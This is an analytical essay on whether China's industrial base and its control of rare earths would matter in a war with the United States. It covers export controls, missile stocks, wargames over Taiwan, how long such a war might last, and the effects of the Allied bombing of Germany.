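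Those licences cut trade sharply even though they weren't a ban. China's exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May 2025. Its shipments to the United States of yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat, fell 95 percent, from 333 tons in the eight months before the controls to 17 tons between April and December 2025, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* (2026). Exports recovered to 20 tons in February 2026 alone, still less than a third of the January 2025 level.

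Exports of finished magnets recovered sooner. Sanderson finds that magnet exports to the United States had returned to their 2024 average by July 2025, but CSIS says American imports never regained their earlier level. Both could be right if July was unusually good, since November shipments were 11 percent lower than a year earlier. China's total magnet exports rose over the year. Sanderson infers that Beijing wants foreigners to keep buying its magnets but not the materials to make their own.

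The licences also give China information, because applicants have to describe their products and buyers in detail. German carmakers had to promise with every batch that the magnets weren't for military use. An American arms maker could still try to buy through a civilian company abroad, but China now has better records for catching it.

### Counting exposed weapons

The most detailed count of American exposure comes from Govini, a company that sells supply-chain software to the Pentagon. Govini calculated in December 2024 that antimony, gallium and germanium went into more than 20,000 military parts. Govini's *From Rock to Rocket*, published in 2025, added tungsten and tellurium and found 80,006 parts containing at least one of the five minerals. Those parts were used in 1,908 weapon systems, or 78 percent of all systems. At least one Chinese supplier appeared in 88 percent of the supply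 chains.

These counts are good evidence that the dependence is widespread but not that 78 percent of weapons production would stop. Govini traced suppliers down to the sixth tier and counted a chain as dependent if it included a single Chinese company, which another company might be able to replace. It also has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Its price data are less alarming. In the three months after the 2024 ban, the Pentagon paid 5.2 percent more for parts containing the banned minerals and 1.4 percent more for other parts. Three months may be too short to show the full effect, though, because manufacturers could have been using up existing stock.

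The drone maker Skydio shows what happens when the missing input is a complete component. China sanctioned the company in October 2024, after it sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio assembled its drones in California but depended on batteries from China. Batteries are a fairly ordinary part that several countries make, yet Skydio didn't expect new suppliers until the following spring, about six months later. It kept supplying drones but rationed customers to one battery per drone, so they had to stop and recharge instead of swapping in a fresh battery.

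Russia and Ukraine both depend on China for drone parts. Russia's only optical fibre factory stopped production after Ukrainian attacks in the spring of 2025, so Russia needs imported cable for its fibre-optic drones. China exported more than 500,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable to Russia in August 2025, according to Chinese customs data. That would be enough for about 26,000 drones carrying 20 kilometres each, but telephone and internet companies must have taken some of it.

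Ukrainian manufacturers buy many of their motors, battery cells and magnets from China, often through intermediaries. One of them, Vyriy, announced its first batch of 1,000 drones without Chinese components in March 2025, three years into the full-scale war. Yet Ukraine made millions of drones while China was restricting exports of drone parts, so large numbers of parts can get past export controls. But China was not fighting Ukraine, and it would have a much stronger reason to enforce its controls in a war with America.

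### Market share and military need

If China makes 90 percent of a material, losing that supply would not necessarily cut its rival's weapons output by 90 percent. Armed forces need only a small part of the supply of most materials, and a government at war can give them first claim on whatever remains.

Each F-35 fighter contains about 920 pounds of rare earths, according to NDU Press. The Cipher Brief gives 5,200 pounds for an Arleigh Burke destroyer and 9,200 for a Virginia-class submarine. At those rates, the 191 F-35s that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2025, plus two destroyers and two submarines, would need about 93 tonnes. CSIS's figures imply that the United States used about 27,000 tonnes of rare earth compounds and metals that year, so these weapons would account for 0.3 percent of that. Even if missiles and everything else made military demand ten times as large, it would be about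 a tenth of the 8,900 tonnes produced at Mountain Pass, a mine in California.

But that comparison treats all rare earths as interchangeable. The main ore at Mountain Pass is bastnaesite, in which samarium averages 0.8 percent of the rare earths and dysprosium 0.03 percent. Ore yielding 8,900 tonnes of rare earths would therefore contain about 71 tonnes of samarium and less than 3 tonnes of dysprosium. The military could get plenty of neodymium from Mountain Pass, but very little dysprosium.

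Samarium is an exception to the usual argument. Almost all of it goes into military products, according to Aviation Week, so a government has no large civilian supply to take over. The market is also so small that few companies would build a samarium plant without a government contract.

Gallium looks like the worst case. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and S&P Global puts American import dependence at 100 percent. But the quantities are tiny, and a proposed project in Tennessee would recover 40 tons of gallium and 30 tons of germanium a year from zinc-refining residue. Govini claims this would nearly replace China's worldwide exports in 2022, but its own figures put the share at 43 percent for gallium and 69 percent for germanium.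 That would still be impressive for one project, and probably enough for the American military.

Market shares can also change quickly. Govini put China's share of antimony mining at roughly 60 percent, while the estimate for 2025 is 36 percent. But refining matters too. For four major weapon systems Govini examined, only 19 percent of the antimony was available without China's involvement at some stage.

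### How long substitution takes

The largest American attempt to replace Chinese magnets began in July 2025, when the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine. The Pentagon also lent the company $150 million to separate heavy rare earths and promised to buy all the output of a new magnet factory for ten years. MP planned to begin commissioning the factory in 2028.

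The Pentagon also guaranteed MP a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium. If the market price were $73, roughly what neodymium oxide cost in 2025, the government would pay the other $37. Without this guarantee, China could bankrupt a new producer by raising its own output and driving prices down. Market prices had risen above the floor by February 2026, so the guarantee may cost the government little.

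Japan's experience suggests that complete independence takes much longer. China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat. In response, Japan invested $250 million in the Australian company Lynas and cut its total rare earth demand by 30 percent. In May 2025, about fourteen years after the investment, Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide. Even so, China supplied about 76 percent of Japan's rare earth imports in January 2026. A wartime effort should go faster, because Japan was at peace and could buy cheap Chinese material for most of that period.

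Both equipment and money would limit a wartime effort. The IEA reports that few companies outside China make the machines for separation, alloy casting and magnet production, and that delivery often takes years. China's October 2025 controls also cover this equipment, which is one reason their suspension matters to companies building new plants.

From 1 January 2027, American law bars defence contractors from using magnets whose rare earths come from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rule covers every stage from mining onward, so a magnet assembled in Texas from Chinese metal won't comply. In the spring of 2026, CSIS doubted that contractors could comply in time. The law allows exceptions when compliant magnets aren't available, and heavy use of those exceptions would mean that contractors still depended on the barred sources.

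Announced American factories could make up to 50,000 tonnes of neodymium magnets a year by 2030, while the United States now imports about 3,000. Even a tenth of that capacity would exceed current imports. But those factories would still need heavy rare earths for magnets that operate at high temperatures, and most of them don't make samarium magnets.

Stockpiles are the fastest remedy. The Modern War Institute values the National Defense Stockpile at under $1 billion, compared with $42 billion in today's money at its Cold War peak, and judges that it lacks usable quantities of rare earths. Congress has since added $2 billion. The IEA estimates that a year's stock of magnet rare earths and magnets for every exposed country outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. The United States could have afforded that, so its shortage is the result of neglect.

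The usefulness of a country's stockpile depends on its form as well as its size. Ore is useless without a plant to separate it, and oxide without one to turn it into metal. Finished magnets are ready to install, but a magnet cut for one missile may not fit another, and a new AI-designed weapon would probably need different ones. Metal or uncut magnet blocks may be the best compromise for a country that expects its designs to change.

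Recycling will add little to the supply of rare earths in the next few years. It could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35 percent by 2050, according to the IEA, but most recycled material today is scrap from factories, and most of those factories are in China.

### What China has to buy

China's clearest weakness is in chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese factories can make the older chips that most missiles and drones use, but largely on foreign machines that need spare parts and expert maintenance. A complete cut-off would reduce output gradually as machines broke down. Chinese chipmakers have prepared by buying far more equipment than usual, and China spent nearly $50 billion on it in 2024.

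Jet engines have become less of a military weakness for China since it began putting its own in the J-20 fighter. Its C919 airliner still uses engines from an American-French joint venture, so losing them in a war would stop production of the airliner but not the fighter. The United States suspended some exports of engine technology for the C919 in May 2025, when American companies were short of Chinese rare earths, and restored them in early July after the two governments reached a trade deal. The dispute showed that each side supplied something the other couldn't quickly replace.

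Oil is the input China imports in the largest quantity. In round numbers for 2024 and 2025, it refined 15 million barrels of crude a day, of which about 5 million came from its own wells and overland pipelines. Outside estimates put its stocks at around 1.2 billion barrels. If a blockade stopped all the seaborne oil, the stocks would last this long:

| Cut in China's oil use | Months |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
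| One third | 8 |
| One half | 16 |
| Two thirds | Indefinitely |

Cutting oil use by half would badly hurt China's economy, but arms production needs only a small part of the country's oil. Most Chinese factories run on electricity, which comes mainly from domestic coal and renewables. China's dependence on imported oil therefore doesn't mean its weapons factories would stop within four months, just as its share of rare earths doesn't mean the United States would collapse.

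China also depends on other countries for rare earth ore. Myanmar supplied 52 percent of its imported rare earth raw materials in the first ten months of 2025, and is the world's largest source of heavy rare earths. In October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel force, captured important mines there and later imposed a 20 percent levy. Exports to China fell by 89 percent in the year to March 2025, then recovered quickly as the two sides negotiated. A naval blockade couldn't stop this trade, because the ore crosses a land border. American mines supplied 24 percent of China's imports over the same ten months, but MP Materials has now stopped sending its ore to China.

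### Months of output after a cut-off

Very little public evidence exists on how long either country could keep producing weapons. The best figure for America comes from the executive who arranged the shipment of samarium from Solvay. He expected it to last his American defence customers more than a year. His estimate covers only one metal and one group of customers, and he was presumably assuming peacetime orders.

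For American missiles and combat aircraft, it is reasonable to assume stocks worth 9 to 18 months of present use and other suppliers able to meet up to 40 percent of it. Small drones have shorter supply chains but thinner stocks, so the estimate assumes 1 to 4 months of parts and other suppliers able to meet up to half of present use. The Chinese estimates are judgements based on older chips and rationed oil:

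| Weapons | Months at present output | Months if output triples |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles and combat aircraft | 9 to 30 | 3 to 7 |
| American small drones | 1 to 8 | less than 2 |
| Chinese missiles and drones | 18 to 48 or longer | 12 to 48 or longer |

Tripling output makes less difference in China because weapons would still take only a small share of its chips and oil. If America expanded missile production more modestly, its supplies would most likely last 6 to 12 months before production had to fall, while China's would probably last more than 24 months. Some production would continue after that.

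A new American missile would most likely take 24 to 36 months to field in large numbers. If war began when the design was ready, the factories making it could run short of samarium or heavy rare earths before delivering enough missiles, unless the Pentagon had stockpiled them or the new plants were already working.

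## Deciding how long a war to assume

Factories affect a war only if it lasts long enough for new weapons to reach the fighting. In a war of weeks, each side uses the weapons it had on the first day, so a larger industrial base contributes almost nothing. In a protracted war, the opening stocks run out and both sides come to depend on new production.

In the earlier production example, the rival built 1,000 weapons a month to the leader's 200 and caught up after 2.5 months. That calculation suits aircraft and ships, which can survive one battle and fight in the next, but a missile can be used only once. If both sides fire their whole stocks in the first month, the leader loses its head start. At an offset of three, the leader's 200 new missiles a month are worth 600 of the rival's, and the rival builds 1,000, so it is ahead as soon as the stocks run out. How soon factories matter therefore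 depends on how quickly the two sides would use up their best weapons.

### Three weeks over Taiwan

The most detailed public evidence comes from a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, describe 24 runs of the game, most of them covering about three weeks of fighting. Three runs used the assumptions the designers thought most likely, and most of the others used assumptions that favoured China. These were the average losses:

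| | United States | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft, most likely assumptions | 270 | 112 | 155 |
| Ships, most likely assumptions | 17 | 26 | 138 |
| Combat aircraft, assumptions favouring China | 484 | 161 | 327 |
| Ships, assumptions favouring China | 14 | 14 | 113 |

In three runs under the most likely assumptions, China lost decisively twice and was losing ground in the third, which ended in a stalemate. At least 90 percent of its landing fleet sank each time, which left the troops ashore dependent on supplies from the air. About 90 percent of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them.

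In all three of those runs, the United States used its entire stock of about 450 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) in the first week. Bombers can launch these from beyond the reach of Chinese air defences. The Maritime Executive's *Study* reports that the related JASSM, designed mainly for land targets, ran out by the ninth day on average. Defense Daily reports that American forces typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles of all kinds in three weeks.

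New production could replace hardly any of these missiles. One production line makes both LRASMs and JASSMs, and The Denver Gazette reports that it could produce up to 860 JASSMs a year if it made nothing else. That is about 50 in three weeks, or 1 percent of what the Americans fired, and even a tenfold expansion would raise the share to only 10 percent.

Better guidance could matter far more in so short a war. Under the designers' basic rules, 5.6 percent of subsonic cruise missiles hit a defended ship, so 450 LRASMs would score about 25 hits. The designers also tried 25 percent, which is close to the historical record against ships that were on alert and defended themselves. At that rate the same missiles would score about 112. The designers didn't model a case in which AI gave only American missiles that improvement, but it would add more hits than quadrupling the stock, provided the software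 was already in the missiles when the war began.

In most runs, the fighting would probably have continued after play stopped. Cancian and colleagues expected a full campaign to take months, and most runs that favoured China were still undecided when play ended. In some of those stalemates, China had fired all its ground-launched conventional ballistic missiles and two-thirds of its long-range cruise missiles. Both sides would then have depended on shorter-range weapons and whatever their factories could deliver.

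Shipyards would matter more in a second battle than in the first. Under the most likely assumptions, China lost an average of 52 major warships besides its landing ships. It has recently built about 20 warships a year, so replacing them would take about two and a half years. The United States and Japan lost 43 ships between them. Even with South Korea's help, they have been building only about eight a year, so replacing their losses would take more than five years. These figures count hulls rather than tonnage, but China would clearly rebuild faster.

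### American missile stocks after the war with Iran

In its war with Iran, the United States has fired many of the missiles it would need against China. The war began on 28 February 2026, and heavy fighting lasted 39 days before a ceasefire in April. The interceptor stocks in the table are CSIS estimates from Samaa TV's *Iran conflict leaves US with reduced missile interceptor inventories*. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the Tomahawk and SM-6 stocks, and the JASSM-ER stocks follow from percentages in JINSA (2026), a report by an American policy group. Most of the output figures come from Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*.

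| Missile | Stock before the war | Stock after the ceasefire | Recent output a year | Planned output a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | 2,330 | 759 to 827 | about 600 | 2,000 |
| THAAD interceptor | 452 | 234 to 278 | 96 | 400 |
| SM-6 naval interceptor | 1,160 | 790 to 970 | about 125 | more than 500 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | 3,100 | about 2,100 | 60 to 200 | more than 1,000 |
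| JASSM-ER cruise missile | about 2,600 | about 1,500 | 396 | up to 860 |

The true stocks are secret, and the estimates disagree. *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) cites sources who said American forces had used nearly four-fifths of their THAAD interceptors and about half of their Patriot interceptors. That would leave only about 90 THAAD interceptors, though the Pentagon says it has everything it needs. The sources were describing an internal inventory report, which should be more accurate than an estimate from budget documents, but nobody outside the Pentagon can check their account.

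By CSIS's estimates, about 1,000 to 1,100 Patriot and THAAD interceptors remained, enough to engage 500 to 550 incoming missiles if defenders fire two at each. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that Iran launched 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of its war. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China's rocket force had about 3,100 ballistic and cruise missiles with less than intercontinental range. The shortage would put American air bases, where most of the wargame's aircraft losses occurred, at greater risk.

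Rebuilding missile stocks will take years. Gulf News reports that in November 2026 the Pentagon was receiving about 20 Patriots and 15 Tomahawks a month. Factories make about 50 Patriots a month, but roughly half go to allies. At 20 a month, replacing the about 1,500 Patriots that American forces used would take more than six years. At the planned rate it would take nine months if allies got none, but the manufacturer doesn't expect to reach that rate until 2030. In August the Pentagon announced agreements to triple Patriot output and quadruple THAAD output (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*).

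CSIS estimates that a batch of missiles takes about 52 months from the budget proposal to the last delivery. Congress has to approve the money, the first missile often takes 36 months or more to build, and the rest of the batch takes another year. A government at war could shorten the paperwork, but missiles ordered on the first day would still arrive in time only for a long war.

Patriot and THAAD stocks were already low before the Iran war. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports that in December 2025 the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, warned that they would stay low until 2030. Shipments to Ukraine, earlier fighting in defence of Israel and limited factory capacity had reduced them. Ari Cicurel, an analyst quoted in Jewish Insider's *As Iran war depletes U.S. missile stocks* (2026), estimates that building an arsenal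 as large as America needs could take 3.5 to 6 years.

The losses may matter less in a fight over Taiwan than the totals suggest. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* reports that American forces used few or none of their long-range anti-ship missiles against Iran, although those were already scarce. They did fire about 1,100 JASSM-ERs, which had some ability to hit ships under Cancian and colleagues' most likely assumptions. In three runs where the designers changed only that assumption, China still lost once and was losing the other two. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* adds that recent purges raise doubts about whether China's forces are ready for an invasion. An invasion would still be difficult, even though thin stocks make an American defeat more likely.

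### How short wars become long

Several analysts expect a war between the two countries to last longer than either has planned for. In *Protracted Great-Power War* (2020), the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argued that nuclear-armed states could fight for a long time because each would avoid the attacks most likely to bring nuclear retaliation. Those may also be the attacks most likely to end the war. For example, Cancian and colleagues advise Washington not to plan on striking mainland China, partly because of the risk of nuclear retaliation. But this restraint would leave China's air bases and arms factories working.

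The American scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that the size and politics of the great powers could make a war over Taiwan long. A great power can lose a fleet and still have the people, money and industry to build another. Its leaders also have strong reasons not to accept defeat. A failed invasion could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, and an American president who abandoned Taiwan would worry about losing other allies.

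Expectations about future weapons can also keep a war going. Both sides would have a reason to refuse a ceasefire if China expected its factories to put it ahead in six months and the United States expected a new AI-designed weapon in two years. At least one of them must be wrong about who will be stronger, but neither can prove the other wrong without fighting on. Each would also fear that a ceasefire would let the other rearm.

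A shortage of munitions can slow a war without ending it. After the April ceasefire with Iran, fighting resumed at a lower intensity, and CBS News described the war as in its seventh month. The United States had shifted from scarce long-range missiles to cheaper short-range bombs, which it could do because it had destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Making the same shift against China would be much harder.

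RAND's *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* describes nine scenarios for a war that lasts longer than planners usually assume. In one, which Taipei Times (2025) summarises, China blockades and invades Taiwan, the United States intervenes, and both suffer catastrophic losses without being able to win. Others begin with proxy wars far from Taiwan. The scenarios make a long war easier to imagine but are not evidence of how likely one is. Greitens (2025) argues that the way a war starts would affect how it drags on, which is a good reason to plan for more than one kind.

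### How a war might end in weeks

China's quickest route to victory would be a fait accompli, in which it took Taiwan before the United States could stop it. The United States would then have to decide whether to retake an island full of Chinese troops. American delay makes a fait accompli easier. In the wargame, China landed far more troops when American forces stayed out of combat for the first week. But Cancian and colleagues judged that conquering the whole island would take many months even when China was winning, so China could achieve a fait accompli within weeks only if Taiwan surrendered.

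Nuclear weapons could also shorten a war by frightening both governments into stopping. OODA Loop's *RAND Researchers Explore Scenarios for a U.S. Victory in a War* summarises a RAND study that finds only a narrow range of scenarios in which great powers fight a protracted war without using nuclear weapons. This is a serious objection to planning for years of conventional fighting, because most wars that reach a third year might first go through a nuclear crisis. But it conflicts only partly with Krepinevich's argument, because fear of escalation could end some wars early and prolong others by putting decisive targets off limits.

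Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Taiwan also makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, so a war could cut off the supply that America's AI lead depends on. Existing data centres would keep running, but expanding them would become much harder. A short war would damage the design lead less than a long one, which gives Washington another reason to want it over quickly.

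Economic shock is better at discouraging governments from starting wars than at making them stop. Many Europeans in 1914 believed their economies depended too much on trade to survive a long war, but the war lasted more than four years. A shortage of weapons may be more likely to stop a war. Cohen and colleagues report that warnings about missile stocks, together with Gulf states' fears of retaliation, helped persuade some of President Trump's most hawkish advisers to support calling off strikes on Iran.

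### What Chinese military writers expect

China's most famous text on war length is Mao Zedong's *On Protracted War* (1938), which argued that a weak China could defeat Japan by making the war last until the balance changed. Modern writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, mostly hope for a short war. Textbooks such as *The Science of Military Strategy* concentrate on "local wars" with limited aims, which China should try to win quickly. Specialist studies of PLA theory describe a plan to disrupt the enemy's command, communications and supply so that its forces can't fight together.

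The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military say that PLA writings also allow for a longer war, including a blockade of Taiwan lasting weeks or months if necessary. The reports predict that China would seek a short, limited war if the United States intervened. If the war went on longer, China might escalate in cyberspace, in space or with nuclear weapons, or fight to a stalemate and seek a settlement. This is an American reading of Chinese texts, which may differ from China's actual war plans.

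China's economic policy may be better evidence of how long a war it expects than its doctrine is. The government has built up large reserves of oil and grain, and in 2024 the Communist Party called for a "strategic hinterland" with backups for key industries. These steps suggest that China's leaders are preparing in case their military can't win quickly. But the steps would also help in a trade dispute, so they don't prove that China wants a long war.

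### Whether a long war would favour China

People usually expect a long war to favour China because of its advantage in factories. A naval blockade, the loss of export earnings, and the industry of America's allies could weaken that advantage.

The US Navy could blockade China's seaborne oil imports from a distance by intercepting many of the tankers near the straits around Indonesia, far beyond the range of most Chinese weapons. China imports about 10 million barrels a day by sea, the cargo of five supertankers. But its oil stocks would last roughly 16 months if it halved consumption, and Russia could send more oil overland.

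Blockades have usually taken years to work. Britain blockaded Germany from 1914, but Germany kept fighting until late 1918. American submarines and mines stopped nearly all of Japan's oil imports in the Second World War, but not until early 1945, more than three years after Pearl Harbor. Japan depended on imported fuel far more than China does. Blockading China would also risk retaliation against nearby countries. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas, and Japan relies on tankers too.

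*War with China*, a 2016 RAND study by Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola, estimated that a year of severe fighting would cut China's economic output by 25 to 35 percent and America's by 5 to 10 percent. Most of China's loss would come from reduced trade, since much of the fighting would take place across its sea routes. This is a strong argument against assuming that a long war would favor China. But a factory that can no longer export furniture still has its workers and machines, and the government could turn some of them to military goods. Weapons output could therefore rise even as economic output fell sharply, as long as the materials lasted.

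America's allies change the balance more than a blockade does. The table uses manufacturing value added in 2024, in round numbers, and then applies the earlier correction for low Chinese prices:

| China compared with | Ratio at market exchange rates | Ratio after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 1.6 | 2 to 3 |
| The United States, Japan and South Korea | 1.1 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Those three and the European Union | 0.7 | 0.8 to 1.3 |

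A full coalition would roughly match China, but it might not form. Cancian and colleagues found that the United States needed its bases in Japan to defeat an invasion, so Japan would be hard to keep out of the war, but South Korea might stay neutral to avoid a war with the North. Europe might supply weapons without fighting, or keep its own stocks for use against Russia. Iskander Rehman, a historian of strategy, concluded in *Planning for Protraction* (2023) that success in long wars depends on well-managed alliances, military adaptability and economic resilience.

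China's advantage would probably be greatest between about the third month and the end of the second year. By then America would have fired its best missiles, and an attempt to triple output would have run into shortages of magnets and metals. Few new American plants would be working, and the blockade would not yet have had its full effect. In the third year, allied factories and the blockade would matter more. The common claim that each extra month helps China therefore holds for only part of a long war.

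### Choosing a length that suits the force

Planners often assume the length of war that their existing forces could win. Japan's leaders in 1941 knew that the United States could greatly outproduce them. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, expected to do well for six months or a year but had no confidence beyond that. The government went to war anyway, with a plan that required the war to be short. It hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to negotiate, but they had no reason to do so.

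An AI leader could make the same mistake. If it has better weapons but few factories, it would prefer a short war, and its analysts may come to assume that a short war is likely. A country with more factories is tempted to assume a long war, as are companies and officials who want money for new plants. A RAND review of past great-power wars found that predictions of their length "were often wrong".

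The assumed length of a war can also change whether the same weapons appear sufficient. CSIS concluded in April 2026 that the United States had enough missiles to continue its war with Iran under any plausible scenario, because use had fallen steeply after the first days. Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* concluded that the United States had less than 10 percent of the interceptors it would need for a protracted, high-intensity war with China. Both could be right, but Heritage's figure assumes a war that is both long and intense, and the wargame suggests that neither side could keep up the opening rate of fire for more than a few weeks.

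A safer approach is to estimate the result for several lengths of war and weight each by its likelihood. Suppose the leader would win 70 percent of wars lasting weeks, 50 percent of those lasting months and 30 percent of those lasting years. If the chances of those lengths are 40, 30 and 30 percent, the leader's overall chance of winning is 52 percent. A planner who considered only one length could report a chance as high as 70 percent, for a short war, or as low as 30 percent, for a long one.

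The two sides partly choose how long a war lasts, but even this estimate treats length as luck. A country that has lost the first battle but expects to win a longer war can keep fighting. The leader's 70 percent could therefore include early victories that turn into long wars. A careful estimate would count only victories after which the rival could not or would not continue.

### Weeks, months and years

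Past wars give a rough starting point. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS calculated in 2022 that 26 percent of wars between states since 1946 had ended within a month and another 25 percent within a year. Few of those wars involved two great powers, and none was a full-scale war between two countries with large nuclear arsenals. Nuclear danger and economic damage are reasons to expect a somewhat shorter war than these figures suggest, but Taiwan's importance to both governments is a reason to expect a longer one.

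A reasonable range to plan for is 1 to 36 months. If a war between the United States and China began, these are plausible chances for each length:

| Length | Chance | Effect of the rival's larger industrial base |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two months | 35 to 50% | Very small |
| Two to twelve months | 25 to 35% | Moderate, mainly through existing production lines |
| More than a year | 20 to 35% | Large, but smaller if America's allies join |

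In a war that lasts weeks, the design lead matters most, but only if it is already in fielded weapons or in software that units can install immediately. China's factories would still have helped by building the stocks China starts the war with.

In a war lasting months, the side with more production lines already running gains the advantage as weapons stocks run out. China would also have time to change its software and tactics, which would most likely take one to three months. A weapon that the United States designed after the war began would almost certainly arrive too late.

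In a war lasting years, China could convert civilian plants and rebuild its fleet, but the United States could also field weapons that its AI had designed after the war began. The result would depend heavily on whether Japan, South Korea and Europe used their industries to support the United States.

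## Judging whether the rival's factories could be destroyed

China's factories would matter most in a war lasting more than a few months, and such a war would also give the United States time to attack them. A strategic attack targets an enemy's industry, energy or transport instead of its forces in the field. Countries have tried such attacks many times since 1940, and output has usually recovered faster than the attackers expected.

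### Repair time and the interval between strikes

An industry under attack can limit its lost output by using any idle machines, adding night shifts, and dispersing production among many small sites. Workers can also repair damage, and engineers can substitute other parts or take materials from civilian goods. Attacks do the most harm when output depends on a few sites that are slow to repair and the attacker strikes repeatedly.

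Suppose each strike stops a plant completely, repairs then restore its output steadily over *r* weeks, and the attacker returns every *i* weeks. If repairs finish before the next strike, the average share of output lost is

*r* ÷ 2*i*.

If they don't finish in time, it is

1 − *i* ÷ 2*r*.

| Weeks to repair | Weeks between strikes | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 28 | 26 | 54% |
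| 28 | 4 | 93% |

Two strikes a year barely affect a plant that recovers in a month, but they halve the output of one that takes seven months.

An industry's total loss also depends on the share of its output that comes from the plants under attack. If the attacker halves production at plants that make 40 percent of a country's missiles, the country loses 20 percent of its missile output. If the untouched plants can raise their own output by a sixth, the loss falls to 10 percent.

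### The bombing of Germany

Germany's arms output roughly tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944, while British and American aircraft were bombing the country. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, compare actual output with what German factories could have made on the territory Germany still held. In the last column, 100 is the output of early 1942:

| Period | Bombs on economic targets, thousand tons a quarter | Shortfall in arms output |
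|---|---|---|
| April 1941 to March 1943 | 7 | 0 |
| April 1943 to June 1944 | 81 | 16 |
| July 1944 to March 1945 | 285 | 123 |

In the last period, the shortfall exceeded Germany's entire output at the start of 1942. But by that period Germany was also losing on every front, so bombing was not the only strain on its economy. Harrison and Voth offer the division into periods as a conjecture.

The earlier bombing achieved little partly because Germany had so much spare capacity. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which the War Department set up to study the results, found that much of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war. Much of the loss also fell on civilian production. A British team compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had seen little bombing. Total output was 13.7 percent lower in the heavily bombed towns, but war production was only 6 percent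 lower.

Ball bearings became the standard example of a target that proved less decisive than it looked. Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. American bombers hit them in August 1943, and by September their output had fallen to 35 percent of the pre-raid level. But the Americans lost 36 of 200 bombers in that raid and 62 of 228 in another in October, and did not return for four months. The Germans used up stocks, redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings, and moved machines elsewhere. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

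Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, claimed after the war that continuous attacks on ball bearings would have halted arms production within four months. Harrison and Voth warn that it is hard to find a German source with a clear reason to tell the truth. Still, the formula supports Speer's view that the attacks had to be continuous, since it implies that the defender recovers most of its output during a four-month pause.

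Aircraft factories recovered even faster. Bombers dropped 3,636 tons on them in one week of February 1944, yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. Buildings had collapsed on machine tools that still worked, and managers spread those tools among small sites. Relocating 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944 took more than 70 percent of Germany's available construction materials. The scattered plants also depended more on the railways for parts.

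### Oil and railways

The attack on Germany's synthetic oil plants worked because they were few, too complex to disperse, and bombed repeatedly. Their output fell 95 percent, from 316,000 tons a month before the main raids began in May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and underground construction.

Bombers shut down Leuna, the largest plant, on 12 May, and workers had it running again in about ten days. After a second raid on 28 May, they restored it to 75 percent of capacity by early July, when the bombers returned. It took 22 attacks and more than 18,000 tons of bombs to keep its average output at 9 percent of capacity until the end of the war. The lack of fuel cut short pilot training and left 1,200 German tanks unable to move against the Soviet advance in early 1945.

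The Allies then bombed railways and canals. Germany's railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in one week of August 1944, but only 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. The British team had unusually good evidence that bombing caused the decline, because traffic collapsed in the 23 railway districts that were heavily attacked, while the other eight showed no loss. Arms production fell a month or two after traffic did, as coal and parts stopped arriving. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the economy.

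Both campaigns came after the Allies had won control of the air. American long-range fighters had broken the German fighter force by the spring of 1944, so bombers could return to the same target week after week. An attacker without that control would have to accept heavy losses or fire missiles from a distance, and would run out of aircraft or missiles much sooner.

### Weapons that Germany never made

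The bombing may have worked even though output rose, because output might have risen faster without it. The historian Phillips O'Brien based a book on this argument. Balloons to Drones' *How the War Was Won*, a review of the book, explains that he counts weapons never made because bombing damaged a country's factories or cut off their materials. He also counts weapons lost on the way to the front. From this count, he concludes that most of the war-making potential of Germany and Japan never reached a battlefield in 1944.

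The Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* estimates that the attacks denied Germany some 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, a period in which Germany reported making 53,000. Germany therefore lost about 25 percent of what it could have built.

Sceptics can reply that Germany lacked the fuel and pilots to use 18,000 more aircraft. The report leaves this question open, and the survey couldn't establish what had happened to many of the fighters Germany built in 1944. Harrison (2015), in *World War II*, accepts much of O'Brien's case but thinks he may overstate it. Counting equipment undervalues the 800,000 men Germany lost at Stalingrad, and a Soviet defeat would have made the air war much harder to win.

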